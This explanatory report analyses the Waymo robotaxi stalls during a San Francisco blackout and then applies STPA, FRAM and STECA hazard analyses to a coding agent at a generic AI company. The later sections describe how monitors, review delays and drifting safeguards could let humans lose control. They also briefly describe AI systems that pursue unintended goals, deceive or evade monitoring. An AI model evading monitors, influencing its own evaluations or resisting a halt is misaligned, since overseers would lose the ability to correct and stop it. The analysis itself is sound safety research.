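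Judging by the real numbers, conditions that night were probably worse than in the 30-second case. Even if all 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second confirmation, 70 workers could have handled them in 50 minutes. The requests must have come close together, taken longer than 30 seconds, reached fewer than 70 free workers, or come repeatedly from the same cars. The 70 workers also had to serve Waymo's other cities.

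Poor phone reception may have contributed to the delays. Two days after the blackout, a Waymo spokesperson told reporters that the outage's "impact on local connectivity" had delayed some confirmations. In its January filing, the company attributed the slow responses to the volume of requests. Only Waymo's request logs could show how much each factor mattered.

Distance can hardly explain the queue. Waymo employs remote staff in the Philippines as well as in Arizona and Michigan, and by its figures a message to a worker abroad typically takes a tenth of a second longer than one to a worker in the United States. Some city politicians, however, focused on where the workers were. At a city hearing in March 2026, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked how the company could justify relying on them in a local emergency, The Voice of San Francisco reports.

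The table also leaves out how stopped cars block one another. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, notes that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. If four of them are lined up at a dark junction and a worker spends 30 seconds answering the third car first, none of them can move, and the third may need a new confirmation by the time it reaches the junction. To clear the jam, workers have to answer the front car first, so requests must be queued by the cars' position on the street instead of by time of request. Smith, a law professor who specialises in automated driving, had seen such queues handled poorly elsewhere in the industry. He warned that poor handling can make delays grow well beyond what a shortage of staff would cause.

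Other traffic makes the jam worse. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell that drivers will go around one stalled robotaxi, but that several together look dangerous. The resulting congestion delays the crews who come to collect the cars.

### A cautious rule, bad management or cars that act alone

Waymo said its confirmation checks no longer suited the size of its fleet and had to be adapted. It had introduced them "out of an abundance of caution during our early deployment", and they had worked in smaller outages. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, took a similar view and said the cars could have avoided the jams if Waymo had let them proceed without the extra check.

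This explains why the cars stopped, but not why Waymo was unprepared. The company knew how many cars and remote workers it had and could have estimated what would happen if many cars needed help at once. Outside the company, Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley had called for emergency planning that included cases where remote assistants were overwhelmed, and in late 2024 a federal advisory committee had recommended planning for emergencies of this general kind.

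Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an "operational management failure". He told Fortune that Waymo could not help so many cars at once and should have suspended the service as soon as they began to have trouble. He said the cars' software did not appear to have failed.

The record supports him on both points. The city received most of its reports after Waymo had suspended the service, because cars already on jammed streets still had to get off them, so waiting for a serious backlog before withdrawing a fleet is too late. Waymo also had a warning six months earlier, during another emergency on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls to the hotline, lasting 38 minutes in total, without an effective response. Waymo dealt with that problem only after the mayor sent a text.

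Waymo's managers explained the delay at the March hearing. They said their protocol was to get passengers to their destinations, so they did not cancel trips at once. They also said that Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the utility that owned the substation, had been too optimistic about when power would return. Their process model of the outage was therefore wrong, partly because it relied on PG&E's forecast. A cautious plan would still have allowed for an error in that forecast.

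Before Waymo released its data, Smith speculated that there was a deeper problem in the design. If engineers treat the cars as independent, each one has to assess every dark signal from scratch, even when hundreds of cars have already met dark signals in the same district. A taxi driver would know by the tenth dead traffic light that the power was out. Waymo's later repairs suggest Smith was at least partly right, because one of them shares information about an outage with all the cars.

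These explanations are compatible. The rule created the requests, treating each car as independent multiplied them, and management was slow to notice and react. More attentive remote workers would not have cleared the queue, and the cars stopped as Waymo had designed them to. The case is therefore closer to an emergent failure than the Tempe crash was. However, most of the interacting parts belonged to Waymo, which wrote the rule, chose the fleet size and decided how many people to have on duty, so it could have found the problem without a regulator's help.

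Because the parts of the system had different owners, the feedback and the authority to act on it were in separate organisations. The city's dispatchers could see which streets were blocked but had no power to order the fleet off the road. Waymo had that power but did not answer the phone promptly. For part of the evening, the link between the city and Waymo was a series of texts from the mayor.

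### Repairs, a freeway ban and two recalls

Waymo has added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, so that managers can act sooner. It can also mark a region as blacked out. Cars in that region then do not need to contact a remote worker at dark traffic lights, Waymo's Chinmay Jain said at the hearing (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The company also gave its hotline staff more training and introduced a system for ranking urgent problems.

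The blackout marking should reduce the number of requests far more cheaply than hiring more workers. But it does this by removing the human check when the streets are most unusual. If the check was catching mistakes, cars will now make some of them. The marking also has to reach the cars over a wireless connection, which a larger disaster might cut.

San Francisco could not order any of these changes, because the state regulates robotaxis. The March hearing ended without binding action. At a CPUC conference on 9 January, Waymo's representative had declined to say how many cars had stalled, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported. Waymo released the number of stops three weeks later, but the city still could not see where each car stopped or for how long.

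The city asked the CPUC to require emergency plans that companies would test with local agencies and update as their fleets grew. It argued that the risk to the whole system rises with the number of vehicles. In response to the commission's questions, Waymo said the blackout had raised no safety or reliability issue that new rules should address. It also opposed any fixed standard for how quickly customer support must respond to passengers, arguing that staffing needs change as fleets grow and cars improve. That is a fair point about normal operations, but the city still needs to know how the company will cope with an event like the blackout.

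The state took its strongest action of 2026 over a different problem on 11 November, when California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes the two incidents behind the order. Three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo pointed out that the construction-zone incident had caused no collisions or injuries, and it stopped freeway rides in its other markets too.

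Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May and reported more than a dozen earlier entries into closed work zones, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. To lift the ban, the company must show the DMV that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards.

On 30 November, Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo had issued two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its driverless cars. One recall addressed 11 incidents since the start of October in which the cars had entered closed freeway lanes. As a temporary remedy, Waymo kept the cars off freeways. The other recall concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

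Each car made these errors by misjudging the road on its own, not because of a queue of requests. The errors still concern the whole fleet, because every car with the same software can make the same mistake. One robotaxi's error may therefore be a reason to recall thousands, unlike a human driver's decision to ignore a road closure, which reveals little about other drivers.

### What a crash rate leaves out

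Potter reports that Waymo's cars have 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and 95 per cent fewer serious ones. The blackout does not cancel this large benefit, and a city that replaced the robotaxis with human drivers to avoid another jam might well end up with more injured people. But the figures measure crashes per mile, which had little to do with the danger in the blackout.

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the distance driven. The car stalled across Grant Avenue hit nobody and drove no distance, so it added nothing to either number. If a patient dies because a stalled robotaxi delayed an ambulance, the death will not appear in the crash statistics.

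The crash rate per mile also does not depend on how many cars are on the road at once. Under the same assumptions as before, each car sends a request every five minutes and 70 workers respond. A fleet of 80 cars sends 960 requests an hour, which the workers handle easily. A fleet of 800 identical cars sends 9,600 and overwhelms them, though both fleets could have the same crash rate per mile. A company can therefore multiply its fleet by ten, keep every car as safe as before and still create a hazard that the smaller fleet did not have.

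Rare disasters are a further difficulty, because years of driving give a reliable average for ordinary conditions but include few large blackouts and possibly no major earthquake. Koopman asked what would have happened in an earthquake, with thousands of robotaxis blocking the road. San Francisco's emergency planners raise the same concern in their filing, where they recall the fires that followed the 1906 earthquake. They want companies to show that they can quickly move their cars off evacuation routes.

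Koopman (2026) also argues, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, that what matters is whether the robotaxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe in combination. The blackout suggests that safety assessments should also consider how many cars share each assistant.

SFCTA had proposed something similar in September 2025, three months before the blackout. Under its framework, a company would move through five stages, from tests with a safety driver to unrestricted commercial service. Limits on fleet size, area and hours would loosen as the company met targets for collisions, unplanned stops, retrievals and interference with emergency crews.

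Such targets would capture much of what a crash rate omits, but totals and averages could still hide the problem. Waymo's 1,593 stops were dangerous because so many happened in the same district on the same evening. Few people would have noticed them if they had been spread over a year and the whole city. A regulator would need to know the largest number of cars stopped at once, where they stood, how long they blocked the road, and how long a car or a dispatcher had to wait for a person to respond. At the March hearing, Waymo declined to disclose how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

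## A step-by-step hazard analysis of a coding agent in an AI company

In Tempe and San Francisco, people worked out how the parts had interacted only after the harm was done. Analysts use STPA to look for such interactions beforehand. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the method into four steps: analysts define what they want to prevent, map who controls what, find the commands that could create a hazard, and explain how each command could come about.

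*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies these steps to a coding agent inside a company that develops advanced AI models. A coding agent is an AI program that receives a task in ordinary language, writes code, runs commands and corrects its own work, sometimes for hours at a time. The agent in this analysis can change the company's codebase and infrastructure, and potentially the systems it uses to train and test its models.

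The company in the example is generic, so the results do not describe any particular company. The researchers reconstructed it from documents AI developers published about their safeguards, from legislation and from research on controlling AI systems, and they made assumptions where these sources left gaps. The company has several safeguards. Automated monitors check the agent's activity, and a person normally reviews its code before it enters the shared codebase. At least some agents run in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with limited access to other systems.

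Carlucci and colleagues define "loss of control" as the point when people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. This is closer to everyday work than what the phrase often suggests, an AI system that has escaped from everyone for good. A company with a working off switch can still lose control if it uses the switch too late.

### Step 1: losses, hazards and constraints

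Analysts first ask the people with a stake in the system what they could not accept losing. Carlucci and colleagues took the company and its executives as the stakeholders and listed six losses:

- intellectual property or confidential information
- the integrity of the company's ethical standards or safety policies
- reputation
- revenue or shareholder value
- compliance with the law
- human control over the company's infrastructure or codebase

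They concentrated on the first and the last. They considered the loss of human control the most distinctive risk of using agents internally, because it can develop gradually without a dramatic failure.

The analysts then list the hazards that could lead to these losses. Leveson and Thomas have strict rules for wording them. A hazard must describe the system as a whole and be something the designers can influence. It must not name a broken part. For example, "vehicle does not keep a safe distance from obstacles" is a hazard, but "brake failure" is not. The rule exists because an analyst who starts with "brake failure" will look for ways brakes fail and may overlook a driver who never got the signal to brake. Leveson and Thomas also forbid the word "unsafe", because the list is supposed to define what unsafe means.

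Carlucci and colleagues found eight hazards:

- The agent has more permissions than its task requires.
- Its output enters the codebase or infrastructure without an effective independent check.
- Automated filters alone decide which critical monitoring data reach a human.
- The safeguards do not match the agent's actual capabilities or autonomy.
- The agent works on a problem beyond the range for which the company has validated it.
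- The agent acts faster than its overseers can detect a problem and intervene.
- The agent influences the tests, monitoring tools or training data that the company uses to evaluate it.
- Technical dependencies prevent the company from safely undoing the agent's work or shutting it down.

All eight can exist while every program and every employee is working normally.

The paper inverts each hazard into three constraints, which are conditions the system must satisfy. For the hazard about speed, the first constraint is that overseers must be able to detect and stop a dangerous action faster than the agent can complete it. If they cannot, the second requires the company to notice the gap and either slow the agent down or hold back its output until the overseers have caught up. If harm has already happened, the third requires the company to halt the agent, audit everything it did in the meantime,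 repair the damage and redesign the system before restarting it.

A constraint at this stage should leave the solution open. "The company must install a faster monitor" would be a poor constraint, because slowing the agent might work just as well and cost less.

### Step 2: the control structure

The second step is to draw the control structure. Controllers with more authority go at the top, control actions point down and feedback points up. The drawing shows who can direct whom, so it includes links that would not appear in a wiring diagram, such as a manager setting priorities. The arrows do not imply obedience. An arrow from the engineer to the agent means only that the engineer has some way of giving it instructions.

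Carlucci and colleagues reduced their company to three controllers and one process at the bottom, the codebase. They analysed the seven control actions below. The feedback is based on their description of how agents, monitors and engineers exchange information.

| Controller | Controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and security office | Agent | Halt it; replace its output with that of a trusted model | Session logs, alerts from monitors |
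| Software engineer | Agent | Halt it; give it instructions; change its permissions | Its replies, proposed code and explanations |
| Coding agent | Codebase | Write code; run commands | The code it reads, results of commands |

While a company is still designing its system, analysts can work out what feedback each controller needs. They start from the controller's responsibility, ask what the controller must know to fulfil it, and then ask where that knowledge will come from. For example, the safety office is responsible for halting an agent that is doing harm. It must learn of the harm while there is still time to act, so it needs alerts from sessions that are still running or have only just ended.

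Leveson and Thomas point out that drawing the map can be enough to reveal a flaw. It may show that a controller gets no feedback about what it controls, or that feedback goes to people who cannot act on it, as happened with San Francisco's dispatchers during the blackout.

In the coding-agent map, both the safety office and the engineer can halt the agent, so whoever sees a problem first can act without asking permission. But each may assume that the other is dealing with it. Carlucci and colleagues list this diffusion of responsibility as one reason the safety office might fail to halt a dangerous agent.

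The map puts the whole safety office in one row of the table, though a real office contains automated monitors, filters that sort their alerts, analysts who read some of them, and managers who decide what to do. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting with such a rough map and adding detail later, since a complete one would be too crowded to analyse. But much of the delay that makes a halt late builds up between the people and programs in that row, so this map doesn't show it.

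### Step 3: the ways a halt can be unsafe

Analysts next ask whether a controller could create a hazard if it withholds each control action, gives it, gives it at the wrong time, or applies it for too long or too short a time. Carlucci and colleagues found 22 unsafe control actions across their seven commands.

Whether halting an agent is safe depends on the circumstances, so each entry has to state them. It must describe the actual situation, not what the controller believes. For example, "The safety office does not halt the agent while it is producing harmful output" is a proper entry, but "The safety office does not halt the agent because it thinks the output is harmless" includes a cause, which belongs to the next step. Analysts keep an entry even if a safeguard already exists, because the safeguard may fail.

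The table fills in every possibility for the safety office's halt command.

| How the halt is unsafe | Circumstances | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent is producing harmful output | The harm continues |
| Wrongly given | The agent is working normally | A change stays half finished, or shared files stay locked |
| Too early | Nobody yet knows whether anything is wrong | As above; staff may also trust the next halt less |
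| Too late | The agent has already produced harmful output | Other programs may have picked up the output, or the damage may be permanent |
| Stopped too soon | Engineers restart the agent before they have found the cause | The agent repeats the error |
| Kept up too long | The agent was in the middle of closing a security hole | The hole stays open |

"Not given", "wrongly given" and "too late" are the paper's entries for the safety office. "Too early" is adapted from its entry for the engineer's halt command. The last two rows are additions, because Carlucci and colleagues left the duration column empty. Their choice fits the rule in the *Handbook* that only continuous actions, such as pressing a brake pedal, have a duration, since ending one running copy of an agent is a single command.

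In practice, though, a company might well keep an agent suspended while it investigates. In Leveson and Thomas's method, analysts can split a continuous action like this into a command to start and a command to stop, then ask whether each could come too early or too late. Restarting the agent before the investigation is finished would be a "resume" command given too early. But none of the seven commands in the paper puts a halted agent back to work, so its analysis does not cover this possibility.

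The unrepaired security hole in the last row does not clearly belong to any of the eight hazards. According to the *Handbook*, an unsafe control action without a matching hazard may mean that the list of hazards is incomplete, and the analysts should go back to step 1. This makes STPA more iterative than its numbered steps suggest.

### Step 4: why the halt comes too late

The fourth step is to write loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could come about or why a correct one might have no effect. Carlucci and colleagues sorted them into four classes:

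- The controller has correct information but makes the wrong decision or takes too long over it.
- The controller's information is wrong, missing or late.
- The controller gives the right command, but it does not get through.
- The command gets through, but the process does not respond as expected.

The researchers had a language model generate about 250 scenarios, which they then checked. A second copy of the model grouped these into 35 general patterns. Because a language model influenced which scenarios came up, the researchers treat the patterns as candidates rather than a complete list. The number of patterns in each class also does not measure how often such scenarios happen.

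The paper traces the late halt to four patterns. The first two concern information. The signal may sit in a queue before it reaches the safety office, or it may arrive among so many routine alerts that nobody notices it in time. The third concerns the decision. The office may recognise the problem but have to follow a procedure that takes too long. In the fourth, the halt works but no longer helps, because other automated systems have already picked up the harmful output.

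Anthropic and OpenAI both described checking agents' sessions after the sessions had ended, so the information this monitoring provides is delayed. Carlucci and colleagues cite a figure from OpenAI of about 30 minutes before review. With that delay, an analyst who opens an alert sees what the agent was doing at least half an hour earlier. The safety office's process model may therefore be out of date, even if it was accurate at the time of the session.

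A company may also choose a slow decision procedure on purpose. Having a second team confirm an alert before anyone halts an agent avoids many needless interruptions. Uber's engineers added the one-second delay in Tempe for a similar reason.

An invented example shows how the two delays combine. An engineer asks an agent to delete all files that nobody has opened for a year. The agent follows the instruction and deletes backups too, because people rarely open backups unless something has gone wrong. The half-hour before the analyst reads the alert is OpenAI's figure, and the other times are made up.

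| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent starts deleting files, including backups of current projects |
| 10:20 | It finishes the first batch, which the monitor flags, and continues with the next |
| 10:40 | It deletes the only copy of the company's old safety-test records |
| 10:50 | An analyst reads the alert about the first batch |
| 11:35 | The safety office completes its procedure and decides to halt the agent |
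| 11:36 | The agent stops |

Until 10:40, the company could have replaced everything the agent had deleted, because the original projects still existed. To be useful, the halt had to come within 40 minutes. The company took 50 minutes to notice the problem, 45 to decide and one to carry out the decision, for a total of 96.

Removing only one of the delays would not have saved the records. The halt would have come after 51 minutes if the office had decided instantly, and after 46 if the analyst had seen the problem instantly. A manager responsible only for the monitoring, or only for the decision procedure, could therefore eliminate the delay in that area and still lose the records.

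### From the late halt to a requirement

Leveson and Thomas turn each unsafe control action into a requirement by reversing it. If halting the agent too late is unsafe, the safety office must halt it soon enough. To be useful, "soon enough" needs a number, and the example shows where to get one:

time to notice + time to decide + time to carry out the halt < time until the damage is permanent

The right-hand side depends on what the agent is allowed to do, so the company has to estimate it for each kind of task. Here it is 40 minutes. The company could then divide this time among the people and programs involved. For instance, it could require that an alert reach an analyst within ten minutes of a suspicious action and that a decision follow within another ten. With one minute to carry out the halt, the total is 21 minutes, which leaves 19 minutes for delays.

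Carlucci and colleagues express the same idea as a constraint that detection and intervention must be faster than the agent's "operational velocity". They link this constraint to the hazard about speed, but they do not link the late halt to that hazard. They trace the halt mainly to the hazard of safeguards not matching the agent's capabilities. Both links make sense, but a reader who followed only the paper's cross-references from the late halt could miss the constraint that fits it best.

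The company can meet the requirement in two ways. The first is to shorten the left-hand side by monitoring sessions while they run and letting the analyst on duty halt an agent without asking anyone. This makes a wrongly given halt, another entry in the table, more likely. According to Carlucci and colleagues, OpenAI reported about 1,000 moderately severe alerts that were investigated further over five months, or six or seven a day. If analysts halted an agent each time, they would often interrupt normal work, and engineers might lose trust and start to resist. The paper lists this loss of trust as a separate loss scenario, along with the opposite one, in which an earlier safety failure makes a controller much too quick to act.

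The company can also lengthen the right-hand side, for example by keeping deleted files recoverable for a day. The safety office could then take its 96 minutes without losing any files. This corresponds to the paper's second constraint for the speed hazard, under which the company holds back the agent's output until oversight catches up. It is probably the cheaper solution for deletions and code changes, but it is less useful for actions that take effect outside the company at once, such as sending an email.

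The paper shows that a late halt is possible under arrangements like those AI companies have described, but not that one has happened. The researchers had no access to any company's incident records or response times, so they also declined to rank the hazards by likelihood or severity. A company with this information could check the inequality for each type of task fairly easily.

### Why a search for broken parts can miss the late halt

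Safety engineers had well-established methods long before STPA. One is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which they list every component, the ways it can fail and what each failure would do to the system. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) gives an example with two amplifiers that work in parallel, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of failing. In 90 per cent of failures the amplifier stops conducting and the other one keeps working. The remaining 10 per cent are short circuits and other faults, which NASA assumes will make the system fail. Each amplifier therefore has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a system failure, and together they have a chance of about two in 10,000.

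This is valuable information for anyone who builds amplifiers. Engineers could make a similar table for the safety office in the example, with rows for the monitor, the analyst, the decision procedure and the halt command. The monitor might crash, the analyst might be ill or the command might not reach the agent. But on the morning in question, the monitor flagged the deletions, the analyst read the alert within the usual half-hour, the office followed its procedure and the agent stopped when told to, so every row would show a working component.

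Slowness can count as a failure in such a table if someone has set a time limit for the component. Here each component kept to its own schedule, but the limit that mattered was 40 minutes for all of them together, and nobody was responsible for the total.

In a fault tree, engineers work in the opposite direction, from the event they fear back to its causes. They join the causes with AND gates, which require all the causes below them to occur, and OR gates, which require only one. They can then use the tree to estimate the probability of the event and find the critical combinations of failures, which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) calls "minimal cut sets".

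Suppose the top event is "the safety office does not stop the agent", and an OR gate connects it to the same four components. If each component independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing, the top event has a probability of about 0.4 per cent, so the office would seem to succeed 99.6 per cent of the time. But with the times in the example, the office would halt the agent 56 minutes too late whenever all four components worked.

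Carlucci and colleagues rejected fault trees for tracing accidents to the failure of individual parts. Engineers often use them that way, but a fault tree can also include faults, which analysts distinguish from failures. If a drawbridge opens at the wrong moment because its attendant gave the command too soon, the bridge has not failed, since it responded correctly to the command, but the mistimed opening is still a fault and can go into the tree. An engineer could likewise add "halt arrives after permanent damage" as a branch.

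However, the engineer would have to think of that branch first. In STPA, the analyst has to consider "too late" for every command in the control structure, including commands that have never caused trouble. In this example, STPA's advantage is that it makes the analyst ask about timing, even if the answer could also go into a fault tree. Leveson and Thomas claim more broadly that STPA finds everything the older methods find and more, but one example cannot settle that.

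The researchers had further reasons for not using the older methods. An event tree starts from an initiating event, such as a power cut, and branches according to which safety systems and operators then succeed or fail, but a gradual loss of control may have no initiating event. Probabilities would also be hard to estimate, because no catastrophic loss of control has occurred from which to calculate a rate. STPA avoids this second difficulty without solving it, because it doesn't produce probabilities. A company deciding how many backup monitors to buy would still do better with an FMEA.

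### Causes that are specific to AI

The general guidance for step 4 comes from systems such as aircraft brakes. An analyst who follows it will think of late signals and wrong beliefs, but may overlook how an AI system differs from a brake. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) compiled a table of prompts to fill this gap. They went through a simple control loop, in which people control a process that contains an AI system, and asked at each point how the AI system's characteristics could affect the loop.

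Several of their prompts apply to the late halt. An AI system may process information much faster than the people who control it, which Barrett and colleagues expect to make commands with the wrong timing or duration especially hard to prevent. The system may also know more than its controllers, so an analyst may need a long time to tell whether an action is dangerous. A third prompt is the system's value to the company. If hundreds of engineers depend on an agent, the safety office has a reason to hesitate before switching it off.

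Another entry in their table concerns an AI system that has goals its designers did not intend and follows commands only when they do not interfere with those goals. Such a system would undermine the inequality above, in which a halt takes effect once someone orders it. A company could notice the problem and decide to halt the agent in time, but still fail to stop it.

It is debatable whether a conventional engineering method such as STPA can cope with such a system. Barrett and colleagues argue by analogy that it might, since analysts have applied STPA to organisations in which a chief executive controls thousands of people who collectively know far more than the executive does. But they concede that AI systems may differ from people in their speed, in how hard they pursue a goal and in how widely they can deceive. They leave open whether the framework would work for systems much more capable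 than humans. They suggest that if such a system could not be controlled, trying to draw its control structure might at least show the designers that they should not build it.

The researchers demonstrated their table on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. They did not compare it with other frameworks or claim that it was the best one. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied the method to an AI company's internal research agent and concluded that it can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss. The three studies are not fully independent, because Fillingham co-wrote both the Barrett and the Carlucci papers, and both teams thank Mylius for his advice.

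### Whose losses count

Carlucci and colleagues drew the boundary of their system around the company. Leveson and Thomas recommend including whatever the designers have some control over, and an AI company can change its own monitoring but not the law or its competitors' plans. Carlucci and colleagues argue that mixing the company's level with society's would have made the analysis too diffuse to produce requirements anyone could act on. The inequality for the late halt supports their argument, since the company could meet it without waiting for anyone else.

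They acknowledge that this choice seems to understate the stakes. All six losses on their list are losses to the company. If someone stole the company's most advanced model, the list would cover the lost intellectual property, and perhaps some lost revenue and reputation, but not any harm the thief did to other people with the model.

In the paper, society is a stakeholder at a higher level, where a loss for the company can become a danger. In STPA terms, the theft of the model is a loss for the company because its property is gone, whatever happens next. For society the theft is a hazard, because people whom nobody supervises now have a powerful model. Whether this leads to a loss for society, such as a serious cyberattack, depends on who they are and what they want.

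Analysts can draw the boundary at the company and still count losses outside it. Leveson and Thomas explain boundaries using a nuclear power plant. The plant's engineers cannot control the wind or move the nearest city, so both lie outside the system. The hazard is that the plant releases radioactive material, which the engineers can prevent, and the losses include the deaths of people who live nearby. Carlucci and colleagues could have kept their boundary and added "harm to the public" as a seventh loss. Their list is narrow because of the stakeholders they chose.

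This choice can affect the requirements. A company that compares the cost of a needless halt only with the value of its own code may wait for firmer evidence before it stops an agent. If it also counted possible harm to outsiders, it would have reason to act on weaker evidence.

Even if a loss were added to the list, all three controllers in the map would still be inside the company, and none of them could make it spend more on monitoring than it wants to. The detailed analysis by Barrett and colleagues also excludes regulators, higher management, and harm from interactions between separate AI systems. Both studies therefore cover the lower levels of the systems-of-systems view, from the human-AI pair to the organisation or part of it. An analysis for society would need at least one more controller, such as a regulator that can order changes, and that regulator would need feedback about what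 happens inside the company.

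## How an AI company's safeguards weaken, and who outside can see it

A company could set a time limit for halting a coding agent, meet it at first, and miss it a year later without anyone breaking a rule. STPA finds flaws in a control structure as its designers intended it to work. To study how a sound design can weaken in daily use, Carlucci and colleagues applied the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to the same generic AI company. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel set out FRAM in a 2012 book.

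### How ordinary variation adds up

FRAM breaks work down into functions, which are activities such as reviewing code, not people or machines. Each function has up to six aspects. The examples here are for the step where a company accepts an agent's code into its shared codebase.

| Aspect | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the activity, or what it transforms | A proposed code change |
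| Output | The result | Accepted or rejected code |
| Precondition | What must be true before it starts | The automated tests have finished |
| Resource | What it uses up | Reviewers' time |
| Control | What regulates it | The company's review rules |
| Time | Limits on when it happens or how long it takes | A release deadline |

A coupling exists when the output of one function serves as an aspect of another. For instance, the safety team produces the review rules, which are the control for code review. If the team relaxes the rules, more bad code will get through even if the reviewers follow them perfectly. The analyst asks what happens when several functions are at the weak end of their normal range at once, with each still acceptable by itself.

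When several safeguards weaken at once, a company's overall protection can weaken much more than any one of them. Suppose three independent checks each miss one harmful change in ten, so that one in 1,000 gets past all three. If each check's miss rate doubles to two in ten, eight in 1,000 get through, an eightfold increase. Even more would get through if the checks had developed the same blind spot, because the second and third would then miss the same changes as the first.

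Carlucci and colleagues modelled four everyday functions. Engineers give the agent tasks, the agent writes code, reviewers and automated tests check it before it is accepted, and monitors check the agent's sessions. Two background functions supply the computing infrastructure and the company's policies. The monitors work after a session has ended, so a reviewer may have to accept or reject the code before the monitors' risk score arrives.

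### Four ways to lose safety margin

The researchers found four patterns by which such a company could lose control of its agents without any single safeguard failing. In one, which they call correlated drift, the trouble starts with the policies, which shape all four everyday functions. Over weeks and months, staff grant the agent more exceptions to its permissions and remove monitoring rules that have never caught a real problem. They leave the review requirements unchanged while the number of code changes grows. Each choice is reasonable, but staff make all of them under the same pressures: they want to work faster, are tired of alerts and increasingly trust the agent. The safeguards therefore weaken together, and a problem that gets past one becomes more likely to get past the rest.

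A new model can suddenly open a similar gap because it behaves differently from its predecessor, while the monitors are still set for the old one. This could happen if a company gives its staff a new model before testing is finished.

People can also come to judge the agent by the standard of its own earlier code. Engineers accept the code, tests and documentation it writes, and the agent reads them as background for its next task. After some months, much of what reviewers regard as normal is the agent's own work. If the agent tends to overlook a kind of security flaw, the tests it wrote probably won't detect it either.

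The last pattern involves the explanation that an agent submits with its code. Reviewers who read it before or alongside the code tend to check whether the code matches the explanation instead of working out for themselves what the code does. Carlucci and colleagues expect this to affect careful reviewers as well as rushed ones, so giving reviewers more time would not solve it. A company could have reviewers write down what the code does before they open the explanation, although this would slow them down.

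These patterns are hypotheses. FRAM is meant for analysts who watch people at work, but the researchers had only public documents, which describe how companies intend the work to happen. As with the STPA scenarios, a language model suggested candidate patterns, and the researchers discarded some that did not hold up. They also had to drop FRAM's assumption that technology varies little, which is untrue of AI agents. FRAM also assumes that everyone is doing their best, so it does not cover an agent that deliberately evades its monitors. A company could test for correlated drift quite easily by counting its permission exceptions and measuring how long reviewers spend on each change.

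### How much of the agents' work people read

The companies' published accounts suggest that people review very little of what automated systems check. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its automated monitor covered about 99.9 per cent of its internal coding traffic. In April, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a similar arrangement in which automated filters pass on about 30 summaries a week for people to review. Its staff often gave the monitored model tasks that lasted hours or a whole day. People also reviewed code before it entered Anthropic's shared codebase, but the company added its research code to that codebase less consistently.

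The volume of work is growing. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. This is very loose evidence, because they voted with emoji on Slack. But even a much smaller increase would strain a fixed number of reviewers, much as a surge in requests overwhelmed Waymo's remote workers. If the number of agent sessions increases tenfold and people still read 30 summaries a week, the share of sessions they see falls to a tenth of what it was. Longer summaries covering more sessions wouldn't solve this, because readers would have less time for each session.

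Anthropic also acknowledged that it had not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations catch misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. The company therefore had more evidence of how many human checks it made than of how well they worked.

### What the published policies leave out

Someone in the company has to notice when rules no longer fit the work. To find out who, Carlucci and colleagues used Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA). Cody Fleming developed this method at MIT in 2015 to examine a system before anyone builds it. The analyst starts from a "concept of operations", a document that explains who will control what and what feedback they will get.

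AI companies do not publish such a document, so the researchers assembled one from the safety policies and risk reports of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and from Californian and European law. Where these sources did not name a controller or a source of feedback, the researchers recorded a gap instead of guessing. They also listed what would have to be true for the arrangement to make sense. They then checked each item on the list against outside evidence, such as research and whistleblowers' accounts, and marked it as supported, violated or unknown.

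The documents were fairly detailed about monitoring and access controls. They had much less to say about who looks after the rules:

- **Duties with no named owner.** The documents do not identify who maintains the access policy, who assesses catastrophic risk, who can pause or restrict a model, or who reports incidents. California's law requires both the risk assessments and the incident reports.
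- **Rules with no one charged to update them.** The documents describe the sandbox, access controls, list of permitted commands and automated security tests, but not who writes the policy behind each. Reviewers examine one code change at a time, so they are badly placed to see what hundreds of exceptions add up to.
- **Authority to widen but not to narrow.** A senior safety officer can approve temporary internal use of a model before a full audit. The researchers found no named counterpart with the power to reduce a model's use.

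The second gap makes correlated drift more likely, because the missing person is the one who should notice it.

A company may well have people doing these jobs without publishing their titles, as Carlucci and colleagues accept. There is also some evidence that companies can restrain themselves. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that by September 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. But slowing the training of a future model is different from restricting one that hundreds of engineers already use. An outsider still cannot tell from the published policies who would decide to restrict a model in use, or on what evidence.

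### METR's assessment of Anthropic

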